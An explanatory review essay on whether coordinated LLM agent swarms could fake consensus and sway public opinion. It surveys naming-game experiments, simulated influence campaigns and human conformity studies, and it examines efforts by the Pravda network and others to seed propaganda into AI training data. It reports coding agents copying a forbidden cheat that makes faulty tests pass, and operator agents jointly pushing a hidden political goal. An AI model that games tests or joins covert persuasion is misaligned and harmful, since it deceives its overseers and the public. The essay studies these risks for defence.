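Schroeder and colleagues think a swarm could coordinate without constant orders and might in time drop the constraints its makers built in. Three claims are easy to confuse here: agents might converge on a convention, such as using the same slogan; they might pursue a hidden goal together, such as getting a candidate elected; and they might influence real people. Agents could agree on a slogan without persuading anyone, since people are free to ignore them.

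The article's short reference list includes two experiments on agents living or playing together. In the older one, *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues gave 25 LLM agents names, jobs and memories in a simulated town. When the researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, the agents passed on invitations and several turned up at the right time.

### The naming game

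The other experiment is the main evidence for the claim about norms. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a game that rewarded them for using the same name for something. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025, and Baronchelli also co-wrote the *Science* article.

A typical group had 24 agents, all running the same model. In each game, the software picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if they differed, both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five games. The prompt described a game between two players, so it didn't tell the agents that they belonged to a group, and nobody rewarded the group for agreeing.

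An agent has no memory in its first game, and most pairs fail to match. If an agent plays Q and its partner plays M, both lose points and each is then paired with a different agent. In a simpler version with two letters, agents running Llama 3.1 switched letters after a first failure 97.3% of the time and kept their letter after a first success 99.4% of the time. Agents therefore play a letter more often once it has produced some matches, which produces more matches. Several letters are about equally popular for a while, then one becomes more popular than the rest and soon every agent plays it.

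With three of the four models, groups agreed on a letter by round 15, but groups running Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, at about the same speed, and so did groups that chose from the whole alphabet.

All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M in the two-letter game, although individual agents showed no initial preference for it. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked the model for 10,000 opening moves, it chose M 5,079 times and Q 4,921 times, which is within the range of chance. The preference developed as the agents played, because they responded differently to similar experiences with the two letters. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next in 84.8% of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45.1%. The researchers call the result collective bias.

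The evidence from Claude 3.5 Sonnet was weaker. Its groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs, and 40 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn the agreement. They started with a group in which every agent remembered only one letter, and added agents that always played the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of these committed agents that changed the whole group's convention. The stronger letter is M, which groups tended to choose when they started without a convention.

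| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the weaker letter | Needed to overturn the stronger letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The figure is zero for Llama 3.1 groups that began on Q because they drifted to M without any outside push. The share of agents needed to change a group's choice ranged from none to two-thirds, so there is no general threshold, and these figures apply only to AI agents. They also suggest that an operator can't count on a swarm sticking to the plan, if a single agent that won't change its choice can sometimes change what 47 others do.

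Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the agreement might be less impressive than it looks. They argued that the models' training data probably covered coordination games, and that agents that repeat whatever worked last will converge trivially. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that rigid repetition would prevent a group from agreeing, since different pairs match on different letters first and would each stick to their own. They also asked the models who they were playing, and every model's answer described a single opponent. This makes it unlikely that the agents were reproducing a known result about whole populations, though the researchers admit that the influence of training is hard to rule out.

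The dispute matters for the science of AI behaviour but much less for the threat, because an operator gets a coordinated group whether the agents worked out how to agree or reproduced a textbook solution from their training data. A bigger limitation is that the agents had only points for matching at stake and no reason to prefer one letter over another.

In a later study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how four models respond to every possible memory in a two-word game, then used the records to simulate groups far too large to run live. Above a certain size, which depended on the model and the words, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. Size could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". A test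 with five agents therefore might not predict how five thousand would behave. City St George's, in its account of the study, calls the setting "deliberately minimal" and notes that the bias concerns which word the group picks, not a departure from human values.

Agents don't always coordinate well without help. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, groups of agents played a guessing game without talking to one another, and those given no extra instructions showed "only little coordinated alignment". Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 naming games on networks of 16 agents and found that a longer memory could help or hinder coordination depending on how the agents were connected, so an operator would have to get both the memory length and the network right.

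### A forbidden shortcut that spread

The naming game is weak evidence about whether agents would abandon their instructions, because choosing a letter breaks no rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is more relevant to that question. The groups Vaid calls "swarms" were teams of coding agents and did not involve propaganda.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions were to leave the tests alone, not to write code that merely fitted them, and to report any task the agent couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test.

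Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each. The other agents saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

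The comparison between 44% and 2% was not a controlled experiment, because Vaid didn't randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbours. Other experiments in the same paper did control what agents saw. When a team's shared record contained one cheat marked as accepted, cheating rose from 9% to 86% among GPT-4.1 agents and from 17% to 58% among agents running a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Those increases are hard to explain except by what the agents saw.

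This is better evidence than the naming game for the *Science* article's idea that agents might drop their makers' constraints. Nobody told the agents to copy the cheat, and their instructions forbade it. But all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on the next problem. Vaid ran the networks on only one model, and in the smaller experiments Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

Agents may also have copied the cheat because it was the only working code they could see. A swarm might spread a trick for getting past moderators in the same way, though Vaid didn't test that. The operator would then have a group that learns quickly but sometimes ignores orders.

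### Working towards a hidden goal

An influence operation needs more than a shared habit, because its agents have to work towards a goal their audience doesn't know about. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues simulated such an operation on a platform modelled on X in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), which they presented at the ACM Web Conference in April 2026.

The platform had 50 agents, all running Llama 3.3. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 simulated ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users sympathised with the campaign and half opposed it.

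The researchers ran three versions, three times each. In one, the operators knew the goal but not who else was working on it. In another, they also knew their teammates' names. In the most organised version, they held a strategy meeting every five steps to review their results and suggest tactics. A separate agent, the orchestrator, turned the suggestions into a ranked list of five.

| Measure | Goal only | Goal and teammates' names | Strategy meetings |
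|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares per operator post by simulated users | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments per operator post by simulated users | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

On several measures, operators given a list of their teammates coordinated almost as much as those that held meetings. Even among operators that knew only the goal, 82% of re-shares were of one another's posts, perhaps because the private hashtag made teammates easy to recognise. Orlando and colleagues conclude that large-scale coordination doesn't necessarily need explicit planning or a central leader.

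The researchers write in the main text that none of the prompts gave agents explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in an appendix they describe the prompt with the teammates' names as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the rise from 82% to 96% could be due to agents following instructions as much as acting on their own initiative. The goal-only version doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that agents can find one another without being told to.

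The researchers supplied the goal in every version, so the study doesn't show agents inventing a campaign. The operators also showed little skill at hiding. Their posts scored about 0.9 for similarity, on a scale where identical posts would score 1, compared with about 0.6 for the simulated users' posts. Left to themselves, the agents mostly praised and re-shared one another, much as older and cruder operations did.

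In USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, says "this is not a future threat: It's already technically possible". He is right about the coordination, since ten copies of a freely available model did coordinate. But they did so on a small platform with no human users, so the experiment did not show whether anyone would have believed them.

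### Simulated audiences and real ones

The forty simulated users re-shared the campaign more often when the operators were better organised. The users were the same language model with different instructions, so this result is not good evidence of what people would do. Orlando and colleagues caution that an agent that adopted the hashtag did not necessarily endorse the campaign.

Simulated users can also respond oddly to their surroundings. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, put 1,000 agents on a network, told each how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asked whether it would share the post too. If 2 out of 10 had shared it, the chance that the agent would do so was at most 1%. If 20 out of 100 had, the same proportion, the chance was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Sharing also depended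 on the post's wording. When one of the three accounts they followed had shared a post, agents passed it on 82% of the time if it supported gun ownership, but at most 23% of the time for three other political posts.

Once Baumann and Starnini had measured these responses, they could predict how far posts would spread, so simulations can be reliable for predicting how agents behave. But their study used a single small model, which they told to maximise engagement. A simulated public built from that model would respond as the model does, and researchers would need separate evidence that people respond the same way.

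IO Factory, a simulator that Olejnik and colleagues released in August 2026, adds a numerical belief for every simulated user. Schroeder, Kunst and Cha, who co-wrote the *Science* article, helped build it. It simulates a campaign in ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the results. "Civilians" form the audience and "operators" post the propaganda. A manager agent reads progress reports and sends the operators guidance, so IO Factory doesn't test whether agents can coordinate without central command.

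In the main runs, 1,000 operators tried to influence 10,000 civilians. In one campaign, they tried to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects. In another, they tried to lower trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and compared each run with a matching one that had no operators or manager. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first campaign raised average trust in Russia and average support for eating insects by 0.13 points each, and the second lowered average trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

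These numbers look like the results of an opinion poll, but no opinion changed. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model acting as judge rates it, and the software multiplies seven numbers to work out how far to move the civilian's score:

change = persuasiveness of the post × trust in its source × the civilian's own weight × a discount for repetition × the update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

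Suppose the judge rates a post's persuasiveness at 0.5 with a confidence of 0.8, the civilian's trust in the source is 0.4, the update rate is 0.1, and the other factors are 1. The civilian's score then rises by 0.016, from 5 to 5.016. If the researchers double the update rate, the same post raises the score by twice as much. "Belief change" in IO Factory is a variable its designers configured, and it can't show how a person would respond.

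The campaigns' effects were statistically significant, with a probability below 0.1% of arising by chance. The simulator therefore produces them reliably under its settings, but running it more often would not make those settings more realistic. The same model, Gemma 4, wrote the propaganda and judged how persuasive it was. The simulation had one operator for every ten civilians, a ratio that would require ten million fake accounts on a platform with 100 million users.

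The largest run had 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, but the researchers used it only to show that the software works at that size. They write that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion", and that any real-world claim would need calibration and comparison with real observations. IO Factory lets researchers change one assumption at a time and trace each movement back to the post that caused it, which also makes it useful for rehearsing defences. Someone would have to show such posts to people to replace the configured update rate with a measured one.

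## How could faked agreement change what people believe?

The forty invented residents in the tram campaign could influence real residents in two ways. A shopkeeper who supports the tram sees that everyone in the town's online group seems to oppose it, and she goes along with them because she doesn't want to be the odd one out. Her neighbour, who has no opinion yet, takes their agreement as evidence. He reasons that so many people wouldn't complain about the cost unless something was wrong with it, and he starts to doubt the tram.

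Schroeder and colleagues rely on both mechanisms when they describe synthetic consensus, the central harm in their paper. They expect swarms to plant a story in communities that have little contact with one another, and to "like" posts that repeat it, so that agreement appears to cross political divides. They say citizens then "update opinions according to peer norms more than evidence". They also expect people to treat this agreement as better evidence than it is and pass it on, so that real people would add to the fake consensus. They cite nothing for the claim about peer norms, so support for it has to come from other research.

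### What a thousand voices are worth

Averaging many people's judgments works because their mistakes tend to cancel out. If a thousand residents estimate the cost of the tram, some will guess too high and others too low. But if they have all read the same mistaken newspaper article, most will err in the same direction, and averaging won't remove the error.

There is a formula for how much this overlap costs. Suppose n people make equally noisy estimates, each with variance v, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The average of their estimates has a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the whole crowd:

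effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10.

| Correlation between errors | 10 voices | 1,000 voices | 1,000,000 voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1 that limit is 10, so a million voices count for hardly more than a thousand do. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out such limits for a more general case in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described them as "remarkably low".

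AI models' answers are quite strongly correlated even when nobody tells them to agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine LLMs from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, which would happen less than once if they erred independently. Human annotators were worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on this and two similar sets of questions. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product data, measured a higher correlation between models from the same family (0.53) than between models from different families (0.34).

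A swarm that runs on one model would therefore be a poor jury even if its operator wanted honest opinions. When the operator tells it to promote a claim, the correlation for that claim is effectively 1, so the bottom row of the table applies.

### Twenty posts by one author

The formula applies to averages, so Bayes' rule is more useful for the neighbour, who is deciding whether to believe a particular claim. Under this rule, the neighbour multiplies the odds that the claim is true by how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

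Suppose the neighbour starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the tram company bribed a councillor. He then reads twenty posts supporting the claim, each 1.5 times as likely to appear if the bribe happened than if it didn't. If the posts are independent, he should multiply his odds by 1.5 twenty times, or by about 3,325 in total. That brings them to about 33 to 1 and raises his confidence from about 1% to 97%, passing even odds at the twelfth post. If one operator wrote all twenty, he should multiply by 1.5 only once, which gives odds of 1.5 to 100, so he would still think the bribe very unlikely.

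Both cases put the same words on his screen. What separates 97% from 1.5% is his belief about who wrote them.

Odds of 1.5 to 100 are still too high, because they treat the operator as one honest witness. If the operator would have posted the accusation whether or not it was true, the posts provide no evidence, and the odds should stay at 1 to 100.

A very careful reader could protect himself with a little suspicion. Suppose 60% of honest posts would support the claim if it were true and 40% if it were false, which gives the same ratio of 1.5. Even if the claim were true, only about one honest twenty-post thread in 27,000 would support it unanimously. If the neighbour thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of an operator who fakes unanimous threads, an operator would explain the thread far better than honest agreement would, and his odds on the bribe would rise by less than half a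 percent. The operator's best response is to fake some disagreement. With fifteen posts for the claim and five against, the same suspicious reader should raise his odds at least sevenfold, to about 7 to 100. A swarm whose personas argue with each other could therefore be more convincing than one whose personas all agree.

Honest sources can also agree on something false more often than people expect. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives figures for fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all fourteen will be wrong on about one question in 20 million. In simulations where the hidden scores that decided whether each adviser was right had a correlation of 0.2, all fourteen were wrong on about one question in 2,000. With a correlation of 0.5, they were all wrong on about one in 66.

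### Do people notice a shared source?

Few readers do this arithmetic, but they might still sense that four people quoting one expert are weaker evidence than four experts. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested this with 240 American adults and invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read one article on each side. The other two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The optimistic articles cited four different experts in one of these groups and the same expert in the other. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

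Compared with one article on each side, four experts raised agreement by 15 points and one expert cited four times raised it by 13, a difference well within chance. Inattention doesn't explain the similar results, because participants were good at picking out the names they had seen from a list of ten, and the pattern was the same among those who identified every name correctly.

If four journalists all choose to quote the same economist, readers might reasonably infer that she is the best one. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the articles with essays on a Swedish tax proposal, supposedly written by students who had no expertise and had to cite someone. The essays on the favoured side all used the same six facts, so reading more of them gave no new information. Independent sources added 12 points and a repeated source added 11. In a third experiment, participants had to identify the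 sources just before giving their ratings, and the gains were 14 and 11.

In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister and colleagues (2025) showed 78 American adults mock social media posts about 60 real-world claims. Almost everyone moved towards whatever the posts agreed on, and most people were insensitive to whether the posters had shared a source. Only 23% consistently gave more weight to independent agreement. Consensus was also more persuasive for claims that have a correct answer. If that holds outside the laboratory, it would be easier to use a swarm to spread a story about a miscounted ballot box than to change people's opinions about whether trams are a good idea.

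Repeating the same source does seem to lose its effect eventually. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon, since three or four messages are few by social media standards. They showed 132 people up to ten mock X posts in favour of genetically modified crops. Over the first four posts, it made little difference whether they cited one expert or several. Beyond that, posts citing new experts kept raising people's confidence, while posts citing the same expert had no further effect. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts against the crops, found the same pattern with stronger statistical evidence.

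This is reassuring about botnets, whose repetition is easy to see, but less so about swarms. The participants could discount the repeated expert because her name was on every post, whereas forty personas would each give their own reasons and hide what they have in common. Readers would probably respond to them more as the participants responded to new experts. The gain might be smaller, because the study's experts had university affiliations, while the baker in the tram campaign has no such credentials and offers only her worries about parking.

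### Going along with the group

People can conform to a group without thinking it is right. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on how a minority can exploit conformity. The *Science* paper cites it when arguing that swarms may tip norms.

Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online, divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30, and had them play a naming game much like the one Flint Ashery and colleagues later gave to AI agents. Random pairs typed names for a picture of a face, rather than choosing letters as the AI agents did. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

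The researchers then added confederates who always typed the same new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, they failed, with an average of only 6% of the other participants using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched, and in the groups at 25% to 27%, use of the new name reached between 72% and 100%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

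People switch to the new name when using it earns them money. A person who encounters it only occasionally loses money by using it. As she encounters it more often, using it becomes profitable, and her switch makes it more profitable for others too.

Applied literally, the threshold would require committed personas to make up a quarter of a community. That would take 14 personas in a neighbourhood group with 40 real members and 10,000 in a town of 30,000. But members of the experimental groups all met one another equally often, which doesn't happen on a platform. What people see there depends on who posts most and what the feed promotes. According to PsyPost's *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute*, between 3% and 8.5% of users produce most of the harmful content online, and people think many more users are responsible. A few accounts that post often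 might therefore seem like a quarter of the community.

Ten groups are also too few to establish an exact threshold, and Centola and colleagues stress that they don't expect 25% to be universal. In their model, the threshold rises when people remember more past interactions. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes later work where the threshold depended on the make-up of the population and on who met whom.

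A more basic difficulty with applying the face-naming experiment to politics is that participants had no attachment to the old name, although they lost money if they switched too early. A lifelong trade unionist has friends, memories and perhaps a marriage tied up with her politics, and nobody pays her each time she matches a stranger's opinion. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment can make people resist change. When they gave the simulated people in their model a bias towards the established convention, a committed minority could still overturn it, and needed to be only slightly larger. However, this result comes from a simulation, and the researchers chose the size of the bias.

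*An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (2025) tested how anonymous comments affect people's judgments. A nationally representative sample of Americans chose one of four interpretations for each of ten inkblots, then did it again. Some of them saw anonymous comments the second time, which influenced up to half of the choices. The more confident people had been at first, the less they changed. Nobody has a stake in an inkblot, so half is probably close to the most that anonymous comments could influence. The effect of confidence suggests that a swarm would be most effective on new or obscure questions, before people have made up their minds.

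### When some of the group is AI

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to a swarm, with people and AI agents in the same group. Each group had 24 members, who spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape to randomly chosen partners and trying to make their descriptions match. The researchers varied the number of agents and measured how similar the final descriptions were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

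| AI agents in the group of 24 | Agreement compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8% higher |
| 8 | 23% lower |
| 12 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 | About 4% higher |

With three agents, the group mostly used the people's wording, including words like "rabbit" and "sit". With eighteen, it adopted the agents' description of the shape as a set of triangles and squares. The agents had an advantage because they began with similar wording and changed it less than the people did. This required no planning, since they all ran on the same model.

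Chen and colleagues did not reproduce Centola's result with a stubborn minority of agents. When they told the eight agents to keep their own wording, the group agreed even less than before, although the agents gained more influence over the ideas behind the descriptions. That might still satisfy an operator who wants to disrupt a conversation rather than build a consensus.

In a questionnaire, people in the group with eighteen agents agreed less with the final description than those in the group with three. They had adopted wording they didn't much like. Chen and colleagues conclude that such a consensus may come less from persuasion than from pressure to use whatever has become normal. This matters for the *Science* paper's argument because the group clearly converged while its members' private views went the other way. However, the group with eighteen agents included only six people, so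 the finding needs repeating, and the agents were playing a game about shapes with no hidden purpose.

### From perceived opinion to belief

A serious problem for the paper's argument is that a swarm could dominate what people see, and even change what they think others believe, without changing what they believe themselves.

There is fairly good evidence that faked agreement changes people's perceptions of public opinion. Zerback and Töpfl tested comments that posed as the views of ordinary citizens and favoured the Russian position on subjects such as the 2016 US election. According to the University of Passau's *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, a few of these comments were enough to bias readers' idea of what the public thought. Only one type of advance warning protected readers, and its effect soon faded.

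Evidence that people then act or think differently is weaker. In a *Nature* study, William Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 American partisans on the social network Bluesky one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that people whose feed favoured engaging posts came to see their network as more hostile to the other party than people with a chronological feed did. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. Further tests in the study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, found no detectable change in how extreme their opinions on issues were. However, the researchers only reordered real posts and added no fake ones, and eight weeks may be too short for such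 changes to appear.

A field experiment on Reddit also found little effect from artificial approval. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) followed 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users between April 2025 and January 2026. They gave most of these posts and comments an award, either from an account that looked human or from one that introduced itself as a bot. A short message with the award praised the user's logic, empathy or morals, or said that the post had won a lottery. Over the next twelve hours, none of the awards made users write more than the control group, and lottery awards from the bot made them write less.

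A single award is a much weaker signal than a fake majority, and the researchers avoided political forums. Oda and colleagues warn that users who are unaffected by a simple stimulus may still be swayed by accounts that can hold a conversation. Even so, the result counts against the idea that any sign of approval, however slight, will steer people.

Changing what people think others believe could matter even if their own beliefs stay the same. *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022), reviewing earlier research, notes that people tend to follow the norms they believe their community holds. The shopkeeper may still privately support the tram, but if she says nothing at the public meeting, others there will hear from one fewer supporter. Her silence would then make the operator's fake opposition more convincing. This is a plausible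 way for perceived opinion to change actual opinion, though none of these experiments tested the whole sequence.

### Would people listen to strangers?

How much weight people give an opinion depends partly on who they think holds it. In a 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues, which *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites for comparison, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group. In the shape experiment, participants were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. The difference was almost half a point on a five-point scale, after allowing for how similar the descriptions were.

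A botnet of obvious outsiders would suffer from both discounts. A swarm is supposed to avoid them with personas that pose as members of the group and stay until they are no longer strangers, so the strength of this objection depends on how well the personas work. The discount for machines may also be weaker than it sounds. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70% of participants chose to follow a bot in a small experimental network, and more than half of those kept following it for all three rounds. About half of the participants who had a bot in their network later said they had interacted with one, and it still influenced them. However, the bot gave accurate information, and people may have followed it because it was useful.

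### Real opinion is already correlated

A sceptic could also say that people's judgments have little independence for swarms to destroy. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) points out that people watch the same news, browse the same websites and have the same biases, so their judgments are rarely independent. Talking to each other makes them even less so. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing in which people's estimates became more alike when they could see those of others, and the crowd's performance could suffer. The *Science* paper itself accepts that social influence had already weakened independence online.

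The sceptic is right that if the correlation among real residents is 0.1, a thousand of them carry about as much information as ten, so the crowd would not be very wise even without a swarm. But the formula measures only the random error left after averaging and leaves out bias. An operator who invents residents adds bias in a direction the operator chooses.

Suppose 60 real residents post about the tram, 36 for it and 24 against. If the consultant's 40 personas then post against it, apparent support drops from 60% to 36%, although no resident has changed their mind. Even if the residents all read the same newspaper and are wrong about what the tram will cost, their own posts were a fair record of what they wanted, which a council needs to know before it votes.

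## What other harms does the paper predict?

Besides faked agreement, Schroeder and colleagues predict that swarms could show different groups different facts, corrupt AI models, drive people out of public life and weaken trust in courts and elections. Some of these harms could occur even if a swarm persuaded nobody.

### Separate realities for separate groups

Schroeder and colleagues think agents could fit stories to each group's language and emotions, and that an operator could use these stories to keep groups apart. In the tram campaign, the consultant's personas might warn shopkeepers that construction will close the high street for three years, tell pensioners that the council will cut their bus to pay for the tram, and tell parents that the line will run past the school gates. By the time the town debated the plan, the three groups would be arguing from different claims.

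The paper cites no study for this prediction. The technique is partly old, since the Russian agency's Left Troll and Right Troll accounts addressed opposite political camps in 2016. AI would mainly make it cheaper to address many more audiences.

The plan fails if the groups compare the stories they were told. A pensioner who also runs a shop would see two of them and might wonder why nobody had mentioned both. Schroeder and colleagues' October study of Africa describes conditions that make such comparisons less likely. Where internet access follows region, ethnicity or party, a campaign can mobilise one group and stay largely invisible to the rest. An online correction may also never reach people who heard the rumour by word of mouth. But patchy access also limits a swarm's direct reach, and only about 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide.

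### The Pravda network

"LLM grooming" means flooding the web with slanted text so that AI models pick it up. The term comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report on the pro-Kremlin Pravda network by the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that tracks disinformation.

The network copies pro-Russian material from state media such as RT and TASS and from Telegram channels, translates it automatically, and republishes it on sites for particular countries, languages and politicians. VIGINUM, a French government agency that counters foreign information operations, exposed it in February 2024. A year later the American Sunlight Project counted 97 sites and estimated that they published more than 3.6 million articles a year. It based the estimate on ten sites, each followed for 48 hours, and one Serbian-language site supplied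 over half of the articles. The estimate is still probably too low, because the site for the United States, which wasn't in the sample, published more in 48 hours than all ten together.

People would struggle to use these sites, because they have no search function, scrolling is unreliable, pictures overlap, and "BRICS", the name of a group of emerging economies, often appears as "BRIKS". The sites are easier for crawlers to use. These are the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI developers. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), points to the main site's sitemap, a directory that lets crawlers find its pages quickly. Ordinary news sites have sitemaps too, so the sitemap is weak evidence of intent.

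The American Sunlight Project also considered two motives that don't involve AI. The operators may want to saturate the web so that more people see the material, or to have readers find the same story in several places, because repetition makes a claim feel truer. Either motive is compatible with grooming. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, quote him as evidence of the plan. His remark shows that propagandists were discussing the idea, but not that Pravda's operators had adopted it.

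### Does the text end up inside AI models?

A chatbot can pick up a false story through training or retrieval. In training, a developer feeds a model vast amounts of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A story absorbed this way is hard to remove without expensive retraining. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web after a user asks a question and bases its answer on the pages it finds. The developer can block an offending site from those searches at any time.

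In the *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned with training. They expect false narratives to "calcify in model weights" when developers next retrain their models. To support this, they cite a 2024 paper by Bowen and colleagues on data poisoning in general, meaning the deliberate corruption of training data. That paper is not evidence that the Pravda network has changed any model.

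DFRLab looked for such evidence in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train AI models. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl releases roughly two billion pages a month, so even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up about one page in 50,000.

A model doesn't necessarily learn text that is in Common Crawl's archive. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, the opening of a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. But DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. The researchers couldn't test Pravda's articles this way, because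 most of them appeared after the model's training data ends in December 2023. DFRLab's results support the conclusion that Pravda's text is available to any developer who uses the archive without filtering it, which is narrower than its claim that training data "has already been compromised".

Some developers filter out the Pravda network's content. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, reports that the model's builders excluded the network's domains along with others under EU sanctions.

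There is better evidence that state media that operate openly influence language models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public training dataset for long passages from about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents mentioning certain leaders and institutions.

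Waight and colleagues then gave Llama 2, an older open model, extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

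Commercial models' answers are consistent with influence from state media. Nine raters compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to Beijing 75% of the time. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the main tests on newer models and got similar results. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how they train their models, so the link to state media remains an inference. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has been unintentional so far.

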